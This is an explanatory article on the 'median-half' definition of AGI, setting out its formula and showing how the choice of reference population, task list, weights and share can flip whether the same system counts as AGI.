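# Defining AGI as median-human performance on half of economically valuable tasks

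## What the definition says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad competence comparable to a human's, but researchers and companies disagree about what "broad" and "comparable" require. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, says in its overview *AGI* that the term usually means a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at nearly all kinds of mental work. METR itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. An early definition, from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations where human intelligence would otherwise be needed.

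Some people propose a lower and more exact bar, under which a system is AGI once it performs at least as well as the median human on at least half of economically valuable tasks. The median human on a task is the person in the middle when everyone in some group is ranked by how well they do it. This bar, called the median-half threshold, is one of the task-share definitions, under which a system counts as AGI once it reaches a stated human level on a stated share of a stated set of tasks.

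### The formula and its four settings

Take a list of economically valuable tasks and give each task t a weight w(t), so that the weights add up to 1. Let q(t) be the quality of the system's work on task t. Let m(t) be the median quality of work on that task in the reference population, the group of people whose performance sets the bar. The system's score s(t) is 1 if q(t) is at least m(t), and 0 otherwise. The system passes if, summing over all the tasks,

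> Σ w(t) · s(t) ≥ 1/2

An invented economy of five tasks shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Weight | System at or above the median? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 |
| Programming | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 |
| Dishwashing | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| Home nursing | 0.30 | no | 0 |

The total is 0.55, so the system passes. If the median for programming comes from professional programmers instead of adults in general, and the system falls short of it, the total drops to 0.30 and the same system fails.

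Anyone who wants a verdict from the formula has to choose four settings:

- the reference population, which might be all adults, the people who do the task for a living, or ordinary adults after some fixed training;
- the percentile of that population which the system must reach, here the 50th;
- the list of tasks, together with their weights (each task might count equally, or in proportion to the hours people spend on it or the wages they earn from it);
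- the share of the weighted list on which the system must reach the human level, here one half.

The name "median-half" specifies the percentile and the share of tasks, but not the reference population, and "economically valuable" only partly specifies the task list. Other definitions of AGI correspond to other choices. For example, setting the percentile close to 100 and the share close to 1 in the formula gives a best-human definition, which requires a system to match or beat the best humans at all, or nearly all, tasks.

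Scoring is all or nothing on each task. A system that beats every human proofreader gets the same 0.10 as one that only just reaches the median, and a system that falls just short of the median at nursing gets nothing for that task. A system can therefore be far above human level on half the list and useless on the rest, and still pass.

The definition also includes no test of how a system acquired its abilities, although many people take "general" to mean able to learn new things. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined a "Kludge AI" made by joining the best narrow programs into one system. MIRI said it would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and would lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily transfer what it had learned in one domain to another. The Kludge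 AI would fail the median-half threshold while it was terrible at most tasks. If its builders added programs until it covered half the list, it would pass, but on MIRI's account it might still not be general.

### From the employment test to the survey question

The idea of grading machines by the share of paid work they can do goes back at least to a 2005 paper by Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes a long passage from it. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His examples, taken from the job classifications of America's Job Bank, include dishwasher,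 roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson's lecture slides list the employment test next to the Turing test, under the question of how anyone would know whether a computational system is intelligent.

Nilsson's fraction already has the same form as the formula above. Read literally, it weights every job title equally, so geographers count as much as retail salespeople. His standard for human-level performance is doing the job "acceptably", which is looser than a percentile and probably closer to what an employer cares about. The median worker may be much better than acceptable in a trade with high standards, or worse than acceptable in a badly run one.

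The fraction had no cut-off at one half, however. Nilsson meant it as a measure of progress, and the full test covered all the jobs. He expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things. Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) quotes, he made the weaker claim that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could take over most of the tasks people perform for pay. This claim makes the ability to do most paid tasks necessary for human-level AI, but leaves open whether machines could have that ability without being generally intelligent. The median-half threshold treats much the same condition as sufficient, a step that someone could reject while accepting everything Nilsson wrote.

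MIRI adopted the employment test as its working definition of AGI in 2013, though it expected to choose a new one within the following 20 years. It listed the test last of four, in apparent order of difficulty, after a 30-minute conversation that fools half the judges, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a degree at a human university. MIRI also cited Nilsson's own amendment to the test. He thought many of today's jobs would disappear for ordinary economic reasons, as making buggy whips did, so it was enough that machines could automate a job, even if no one used them to do it. The median-half threshold likewise depends on what a system can do, regardless of how many workers it has replaced.

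To make the test concrete, MIRI suggested drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Such exams need a pass mark, and a licensing authority's pass mark is yet another standard of human performance. It may be well below the level of the median licensed driver and well above that of the median adult.

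The comparison with a typical person comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, the two philosophers asked 549 AI experts when they expected advanced AI, and 170 answered. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040.

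This wording is close to the median-half threshold. "At least as well as" is the same comparison as in the formula, "typical human" is an informal median, and "most" is a share somewhere above one half. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, but eventually agreed to respond. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. These can differ, because a machine that could do the few dozen largest occupations might cover a great many workers but only a small share of job titles. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, used the same wording in an early 2017 survey of 849 people, which AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* describes. The median AI expert gave 2061 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of such a machine, and the median non-expert gave 2039. Some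 of that gap may come from different interpretations of "typical human" and "most professions", but this can't be separated from disagreement about the technology using the answers alone.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", their version of superintelligence. This kept the share of professions the same but raised the standard from a typical human to every human. Respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of moving from the first level to the second within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Most of them thought of matching a typical person and surpassing every person as separate events, possibly decades apart.

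### OpenAI's charter and the "median human"

The best-known definition of AGI based on economic work is in the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition affects when OpenAI would have to act on a commitment in the same charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

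OpenAI's charter contains no percentile, reference population, task list or set of weights. "Outperform humans" might mean doing better than the median adult, the median person who holds the job, or the best person in the field. The median-half threshold is one way to make the charter's phrase exact, but it is a lenient one. A system can meet it by tying with the median, although "outperform" suggests doing better, and by doing so on exactly half of the tasks, although "most" normally means more than half. The threshold also drops the condition that the system be highly autonomous, unless the tasks on the list are long enough to require autonomy. It is therefore inaccurate to say that OpenAI defines AGI as median performance on half of all valuable tasks.

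OpenAI's other statements do not specify a percentile either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he does not define AGI.

The word "median" comes from Altman, who has called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The quotation appears in New York Magazine's profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), dated 25 September. Fortune (2023) credited the right magazine a day later, but International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* and Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) both credit the New Yorker. The confusion may have started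 because the profile also includes a quotation that Altman gave to the New Yorker in 2016.

The profile presents "median human" as a phrase that Altman uses habitually, and the idea appears to be older than the article. In a January 2023 blog post, *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Daniel Miessler noted that Altman had already described AGI several times as a fairly intelligent and competent co-worker, and had specified a median IQ. Miessler thought this description was inconsistent, because the median IQ is 100 and he estimated that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs something more like 120. His figure is a guess, but the difficulty is real because the median member of the public is not the median person whom an employer would hire for skilled work.

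Altman's phrase also differs from the formula in that "a median human" is one person with one set of abilities, whereas m(t) is a separate median for each task. Someone with median ability at bookkeeping seldom has median ability at nursing. International Business Times quotes Altman as saying that AGI could do whatever one would be happy to have a remote co-worker do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. By that description, a system need not be a competent doctor today if it can become one, and dishwashing is excluded because it is not done at a computer. The formula does not account for the ability to learn, though a user could include it by testing the system after a period of training.

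The median-half threshold combines the charter's "most economically valuable work" with Altman's median human, and takes its method of counting from Nilsson. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported in January 2025 that he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, though he admitted that one can find people who would call any one of those levels AGI.

An exact threshold is meant to fix that sloppiness. Whether this one does depends on whether people who disagree about AGI could agree on the four settings, run the tests and accept the result, and on whether humans would pass. In 2013, MIRI doubted that any single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, and called the employment test a bit "unfair" for that reason.

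## Which humans the median is taken over

The formula compares a system's work on each task with m(t), the median quality of that work in a reference population. For surgery, m(t) could be the skill of a working surgeon or no skill at all, depending on who belongs to the population. There are at least three candidates:

- The whole-population median is the median over all adults, including those who have never tried the task.
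- The practitioner median is the median over people who do the task for a living.
- The trained-newcomer median is the median over ordinary adults after a fixed period of training in the task.

People who define AGI seldom specify which humans they mean. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google could each refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected human, or an average over all of humanity. The random-human standard is much the same as the median, since a system at the median does at least as well as a randomly chosen person at least half the time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores several families of AGI definitions, also notes that human-level definitions often assume a reference class without stating it.

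### Surgery, chess, translation and a restaurant bill

Most adults have never operated on anyone. If an untrained person's surgery scores zero, then m(t) is zero, and any system that also scores zero matches the median, because the formula only requires q(t) to be at least m(t). A pocket calculator would therefore pass on surgery. It would also pass on translation from Finnish to Portuguese, since very few of the world's adults know both languages. In chess the bar is barely higher. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, observes that most people around the globe do not know the rules, so a program that picked legal moves at random would probably match the median adult. (Few people earn money from chess, but it is a useful example because players have numerical ratings.)

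If specialised tasks that the median adult cannot do make up half of the weighted list, a system that can do nothing passes the median-half threshold. Requiring the system to beat the median instead of matching it would help little, because a program that translated one Finnish word correctly would then pass on translation. The whole-population median only sets a meaningful bar for tasks most adults can do, such as adding up a restaurant bill. The median adult usually gets the total right, so a system that often got it wrong would fail.

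The practitioner median is a professional standard. The median surgeon has finished a long training, passed exams and kept a job. Professional translators have usually gone through some selection too, even if only because clients stop hiring the weaker ones. In chess the practitioner median is extremely demanding, because only very strong players can make a living from playing, and the median professional is probably closer in strength to the world champion than to a casual player. Using the practitioner median makes little difference for adding up a restaurant bill. Waiters and cashiers may be a bit quicker at it than other adults, and most of them use a till.

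The practitioner median also changes when an occupation changes whom it admits. If a country makes its surgical exams stricter, the weakest candidates drop out, the median rises, and the same system that passed last year may fail this year. Automation could have the same effect. If agencies replaced their weaker translators with software, the median among the remaining translators would rise, and the software might no longer reach it. Anyone who uses practitioners as the reference population should therefore specify the year.

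The LessWrong commenter proposed to define AGI as the ability to do every computer task as well as the median human after one month of training. For chess, the commenter put that level at an Elo rating of roughly 1000, far below master strength.

The bar can depend heavily on how long the median adult is given to train. A month is a reasonable time to learn some chess, but nobody becomes a safe surgeon in a month, and an adult who starts Finnish from nothing will know only some phrases and a little grammar. So after one month, the bar for translation is close to zero, as it is for surgery, which is a useful example even though it is outside this proposal because it is not a computer task. After ten years, the bar for both is close to the practitioner median, although perhaps somewhat lower, since medical schools select their students and might have rejected the median adult. For the restaurant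 bill, a month and ten years give nearly the same result.

The post's author replied with a version that has no fixed training period. It would compare the AI with the median human after "appropriate training", and the AI would get the same training if it needed it. This makes more sense for surgery, where appropriate training takes years, but the result is hard to tell apart from the practitioner median. Someone also has to decide what training is appropriate for each task, which is another choice people can disagree about.

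### Medians, means and typical people

A list of the medians for each task may not describe anyone. Suppose a group has three people, each with one trade, and a judge scores their skills from 0 to 10.

| | Cooking | Accounting | Welding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Accountant | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Welder | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Nobody in the group scores 2 on everything. A system that scored 3 on everything would be above the median but below the mean on all three tasks. It would be a poor substitute for any of the specialists at their own work.

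Most people are poor at any given trade and a few are very good, so the mean skill is higher than the median. For rarer skills, the median can be zero. If 95 out of 100 adults cannot translate between two given languages and the other five score 8, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4. Müller and Bostrom's survey used the word "typical", which could refer to the median, the mean or the most common score. These are probably close together for a skill that nearly everyone has, such as adding up a bill.

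AI tests use both medians and means. *AI GameStore*, a collection of games for testing AI, sets the median human score on each game to 100. *VISTA* (2026), which tested an AI agent on ten of these games, used a geometric mean to combine the results. A very high score on one game can offset poor scores on several others, so a total above 100 does not show that the system reached the median on most of the games. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to justify any summary of human scores that is neither the mean nor the same measure they used for the model. A developer who follows it can report a mean without the median, and readers cannot work out the median human score from the mean alone.

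### What ordinary adults can do

There are good measurements of the median adult's basic skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a Survey of Adult Skills about once a decade. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, says they represent 673 million people. The survey covers literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. Each is scored from 0 to 500 points, and the OECD divides the scores into levels. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the following average shares.

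| Level | Lowest score | Literacy | Numeracy | What adults at this level can do with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 176 | 17.1% | 16.3% | Take one or two steps with decimals, common fractions and percentages |
| 2 | 226 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and read stacked bar graphs |
| 3 | 276 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Combine several sources of data and satisfy several conditions at once |
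| 4 | 326 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Plan solutions to multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
| 5 | 376 | 1.1% | 1.7% | Judge whether a data set supports a claim |

In literacy, 26% of adults are at Level 1 or below and 57% are at Level 2 or below, so the median adult is at Level 2. By the same calculation, the median adult is also at Level 2 in numeracy. Based on these descriptions, adding up a restaurant bill and working out a tip takes roughly Level 1 numeracy, and 91% of adults are at Level 1 or above.

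A Level 2 reader can find information in a longer text with some distractions and navigate a simple website with several pages. Comparing sources that contradict each other, or following an argument through a long, dense text, requires Level 3 skills, and many office jobs involve this kind of reading. So even for tasks that nearly every adult has tried, the whole-population median may be lower than an employer would accept.

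The median also depends on the country. Adults in Finland average 294 points in numeracy, which is in Level 3, while adults in Chile average 214, which is in Level 1. The OECD's figures exclude people over 65. Including them would probably lower the median, since adults aged 55 to 65 scored lower than younger adults in every domain.

It is hard to survey all adults because some do not speak the language of the test. The previous round left most of them out. In the latest round, they answered a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages, and the OECD estimated their skills from their background. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that this group made up 1.7% of respondents and accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the 31% of adults who scored at Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy. Nearly a third of the group had a qualification beyond secondary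 school, so many of them may read well in another language. Whether they count as low-skilled depends on whether a task has to be done in the local language, as most paid work probably does.

No survey of this quality covers the whole world. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose the world's population as the standard for comparing AI with humans, and use language models to estimate how that population would perform. They give a model a test question, a description of the people who answered it and the share who got it right, and ask it to predict the share in a larger population. To check the method, they had models predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as one age group or country. The predictions were off by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average on a set of open reasoning tests,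 and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren.

The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. By that measure, the models' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close the gap, but for now, estimates of the world median are not very reliable for anything that varies much between cultures and school systems.

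### Who the humans in AI tests are

Most published comparisons between AI and humans use far smaller groups than the OECD's. Romero and colleagues complain that researchers often pick people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowdworkers. They also cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, different sets of questions for humans and models, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has a human baseline of 36 people: twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers. The oldest group had an average age of 27.6.

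How researchers recruit people can change the human score by more than ten percentage points. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared language models with humans at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers got 69.0% right, crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%, and locally recruited students got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be above human level if compared with the crowdworkers, but below it if compared with the students. The paper suggests that the self-described experts misunderstood what expertise the researchers meant, and describes crowdworkers as unlikely to be a suitable control group for comparing student assistants with models.

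A similar gap appears among specialists. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) gave 30 questions about quantum computing to people from universities and research groups in the field. Participants averaged 57.2% overall, and the experts among them averaged 74.6%. Most of the models tested beat the overall average, but only some beat the expert average. Even the overall average is far from a whole-population median, since everyone in the sample came from the field and the median adult would presumably do much worse.

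The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of its first benchmark. For the second benchmark, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's third benchmark, a set of games without instructions. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play them at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. For each level, it then ranked the people who finished by how few actions they used, and took the "upper median" as the human baseline. If four out of ten people finish a level, the baseline is the third-best finisher's action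 count, although the middle of the whole group is someone who did not finish.

Six or more people solved many of the games, so the difference is not always that large. But when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of its games, it means that for each game, some untrained people can solve it. This is a fair way to show that a game needs no special training, but a whole-population median would require the median person to be able to solve it, which this does not show.

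STREAM offers a partial remedy by asking developers to report how they recruited their human participants and to disclose anything likely to have biased the sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), goes further and calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions, including access to the same tools. It sets the education requirement because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. The requirement also makes the standard higher, since adults without upper secondary education scored 43 points lower in literacy in the OECD's survey than those who had it, which is most of a proficiency level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more select reference person, the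 "well-educated adult".

Burnell and colleagues can use something close to a whole-population median because their tests cover ten broad faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Every adult has some ability in each, so the median is never close to zero. The median-half threshold covers paid tasks, many of them specialised. DeepMind's separate scheme of percentile levels for AGI compares systems with skilled adults instead.

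### "Human-level" and the co-worker you could hire

Some writers would rather drop the phrase "human-level". *Taboo “human-level intelligence”*, another forum post, recommends this because human ability varies widely and has many dimensions. One commenter had always taken the phrase to mean the median or the mean, while another took it to mean anything from the 10th to the 100th percentile of human ability at the tasks in question. The post's author replied that the median isn't special, since an AI smarter than half of humanity is not obviously a bigger jump in risk than one with an IQ of 95, 107 or 126. In *Simon Möller's Shortform*, Möller objects that the phrase leads people to expect a system somewhat like a human, which he thinks AGI will not be.

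*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "the level of a human" to have a definite meaning. Even a fixed human baseline would not help, according to the paper, because humans are not general in any formal sense. They are good at the narrow range of tasks they have adapted to and bad at others that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. The paper concludes that human-level intelligence is a "sociological comparison" and cannot be the basis of a theoretical definition.

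This is less damaging to the median-half threshold than it sounds, because a definition based on paid work is a sociological comparison anyway, and stating the reference population removes much of the vagueness. The choice of population still needs a reason, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Practitioners are probably the right population for judging whether AI could replace workers, while trained newcomers are more useful for judging its ability to learn.

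Altman's "median human that you could hire as a co-worker" combines two standards, the median human and the hireable co-worker, which are the same only for simple tasks such as adding up a bill. A system could match the median adult at law or programming and still be useless to an employer. Miessler took Altman's co-worker to be a solid performer, well short of a genius, whom an employer could train to do anything. This is close to a trained newcomer, but his IQ figure of about 120 would limit the newcomers to roughly the top tenth of the population. Their median performance would be higher than that of trained newcomers in general, and could be higher or lower than that of practitioners, depending on the job.

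The table shows the performance each reading requires on the four examples, assuming newcomers get one month of training. The chess rating comes from the LessWrong commenter, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| Task | Whole-population median | Trained-newcomer median | Practitioner median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Nothing | Almost nothing, since nobody can operate safely after a month | The results of a middling working surgeon |
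| Chess | Legal moves at most | A rating of roughly 1000 | The strength of a middling professional player |
| Translation between two given languages | Nothing, for most pairs of languages | A few phrases, for someone new to one of the languages | Work of the quality that clients pay for |
| Adding up a restaurant bill | The right total in most cases | The right total, perhaps a little faster | The right total, at a waiter's or cashier's speed |

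## Which tasks count, and what half of them means

The reference population sets the bar m(t) for each task, but the formula also needs a list of tasks and their weights w(t). Changing the list or the weights can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

### Building a task list

In the United States, the usual starting point is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It covers about 920 occupations in detail and describes the work in each as short task statements.

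O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries in release 31.0, about twenty per occupation. Each entry belongs to one occupation and may be labeled "core" or "supplemental". A companion file, *Task Ratings*, gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. Much of this information comes from people who work in those occupations.

Neither file contains hours or wages. Frequency is not a substitute for hours, because a nurse may check a chart every hour and spend only a minute on it each time. A researcher who wants weights based on hours or wages can start from whole occupations, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes how many people work in each one and what they earn. The researcher then divides each occupation's total among its tasks. If E(o) is occupation o's share of all wages, and a(t) is the fraction of that occupation's work that goes into task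 t, then

> w(t) = E(o) · a(t)

If an occupation earns 2% of all wages and has 20 tasks, splitting its wages equally gives each task a weight of 0.1%. Splitting them in proportion to the importance ratings would give different weights. Neither method measures how people spend their time, so a claim that a system can do tasks worth some percentage of wages depends partly on an assumption about how each occupation's wages are divided among its tasks.

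Counting every task equally avoids this assumption. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did so when they surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task", and used the O*NET list to define which tasks were relevant. This is a task-share definition with the practitioner median and a share of 90%. On a plain count, a task that a few hundred specialists do has the same weight as one that millions of shop assistants do. (Tests of current systems, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use much smaller sets of tasks.)

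### One system, three verdicts

A hypothetical economy with 60 desk tasks and 40 physical tasks shows how much the weights matter. The desk tasks account for 25% of all hours worked and 40% of all wages. A system reaches the median on every desk task but can do none of the physical ones.

| Weights | Desk tasks | Physical tasks | System's share | Verdict at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task equal | 60% | 40% | 60% | Passes |
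| Hours worked | 25% | 75% | 25% | Fails |
| Wages paid | 40% | 60% | 40% | Fails |

A robot that could do all the physical tasks and no desk work would get the opposite result in every row.

Another weakness of equal weights is that the result depends on how finely the compilers divide the work. Suppose they split each physical task in two, so that "clean the rooms" becomes "clean the floors" and "clean the windows". The list now has 140 tasks, the system's share drops to 60/140, or 43%, and the system fails by count as well. Its shares by hours and wages don't change, because the two new tasks divide the old task's weight between them.

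People who compile real task lists also make decisions like this. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, a task stayed on an occupation's list if its relevance rating was at least 10%, until Release 29.0 raised the minimum to 25%. The change affected 80 occupations with new ratings and 466 task statements across 228 other occupations, even though workers in those 228 may have been doing the same work as before.

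Weighting tasks by wages probably comes closest to "economically valuable", and weighting them by hours to "most work". A simple count of tasks is easier to calculate than either, but it's hard to say what it measures.

### Half the tasks or half the jobs

Another invented economy has ten jobs of equal size, each made up of ten equal tasks. System A can do five tasks in every job. System B can do all ten tasks in five jobs and none in the other five. Both can do 50 of the 100 tasks, so both meet the median-half threshold. But B could replace half the workforce, while A could not fully replace anyone. On Nilsson's employment test, which counts jobs, B scores one half and A scores zero.

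Real automation has often looked more like System A. A 2018 study by Brynjolfsson found that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations. Davidson (2023) cites the study in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report on how quickly AI might progress from doing a fifth of the economy's mental work to doing all of it.

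A system like A can still eliminate jobs if employers reorganise the work. Suppose software takes over three quarters of each person's tasks in an office of eight. The employer can combine the remaining work into two full-time jobs and cut the other six, although the software could not do any of the eight jobs by itself.

Reorganising a business around partial automation typically takes decades. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about his report, Davidson says that the tasks within a job are interconnected "in a messy way", because employers have set everything up for one person who knows the full context. If AI improves much faster than businesses can reorganise, he argues, a system that can take over part of a job without much restructuring may be only slightly easier to build than one that can do the whole job. There might then be only a short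 period in which AI could do half the tasks but very few of the jobs.

People easily confuse a share of tasks with a share of jobs. Davidson's starting point is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, but *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes it as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs". This replaces tasks with jobs and, by dropping the word "cognitive", includes physical work that Davidson left out.

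### Leaving out physical work

OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work in general, while METR's definition covers only non-physical work and Altman's remote co-worker works at a computer. In the economy of 100 tasks, removing the 40 physical tasks raises the system's share to 100% under all three weightings. A much weaker system would also pass if it could do desk tasks that earn half of all desk wages, which is 20% of all wages in the economy.

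Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all US wages. If tasks are weighted by wages and the list includes physical work, a system that could do all of these jobs and nothing else would fall just short of half. If the list included only these jobs, a system could pass by doing work that earns 23% of all US wages. Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs, so their estimate leaves out the paperwork and planning in jobs that people have to do in person. A system that could also do those tasks might exceed half on the full list.

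Davidson separates cognitive from physical work within each task. He counts as cognitive any part that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes seeing and hearing what is wrong, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do second by second, and excludes only the purely physical labour. On this definition every job has some cognitive content, and a system with no body can get credit for part of plumbing. But it is hard to assign that part an economic value or a median human performance, because customers pay for the whole repair and nobody does only the cognitive part for a living.

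Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgement, because it treats mental work as more important. They note that Google DeepMind's scheme of AGI levels excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although they seem no harder to test than mental ones. Excluding them makes sense for some questions, such as the future of office work. It is harder to justify in an unqualified claim about "most economically valuable work", which readers would expect to include building and nursing.

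### Work that loses its value

When machines take over a kind of work, it usually becomes cheaper and people move to other work. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that this undermines any definition based on economic value, because once a technology outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will find something else to do. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined that people would work as management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. He finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than people at whatever work they came up with in response to it.

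In the 100-task example, if the system did desk work so cheaply that the desk tasks' share of wages fell from 40% to 5%, its score by wages would also fall to 5%, although it could still do everything it could do before. By this measure, a system could get further from being AGI as more people used it.

Togelius's argument assumes that people will keep finding work that the technology cannot do. This has been true of ploughs and looms, which each do one kind of task. But a system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do could also do the new work, and the definition's threshold would then stop moving out of reach. We cannot tell from the history of machinery whether AI will learn that quickly.

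If tasks are weighted by their value in a past economy, the definition has the opposite problem, because older machines may already satisfy it. The LessWrong user ParrotRobot (2025) points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* that more than half of the people in England used to work in agriculture. Farm machinery now does much of that work, but it would make no sense to say that it can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because it accounts for far less than half of current economic value. The charter's condition that the systems be "highly autonomous" would rule out a tractor with a driver, but not every old technology. Davidson estimates that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them.

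ParrotRobot would measure the share after the economy has adjusted. AI would have to perform more than half of whatever work is valuable by then, so that AI's income would exceed 50% of GDP and labour income would be far below 50%. Another user, robo, prefers to use today's values. Someone in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy went to mechanised farming would get a tiny number, as they would for top hats, and might conclude that neither would matter much to humanity. Robo also worries about a world in which AI can do all remote work at almost no cost but human hands are still valuable. AI's income could then be too small for it to qualify as AGI under ParrotRobot's test.

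ParrotRobot replied that people in that world would not say they had AGI, because the AI could not do most of what they did all day. If tasks are valued as they are today, ordinary software could also meet the definition by gradually automating half of current tasks over 50 years, without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

Each of them has found a real fault in the other's measure. A measure based on today's values gives a system credit for work that people may no longer do by the time it passes. ParrotRobot's measure keeps up with new work, which suits the word "general", but it can't be applied until the economy has adjusted, and it depends on the price of AI as well as on what AI can do.

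Raising the share from half to 95% leaves the definition ambiguous. "95% of economically valuable work" might mean that 95% of GDP goes to computing, that 95% of people are out of work, or that computers do 95% of today's jobs. Someone could make it exact by requiring spending on computing to be about twenty times total wages. But plentiful computing would be cheap, so spending might never reach that level, even with AI far more capable than any person.

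### Fixing the list at a date

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task that was worth 0.1% of the total in 2020 keeps that weight even if its price later collapses, so a system cannot stop qualifying because it made work cheap. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed date, comparing machines with the people paid to do each task in 2019. Anyone who fixes a date for the median-half threshold has to use the same date for the task list, the weights and the human medians.

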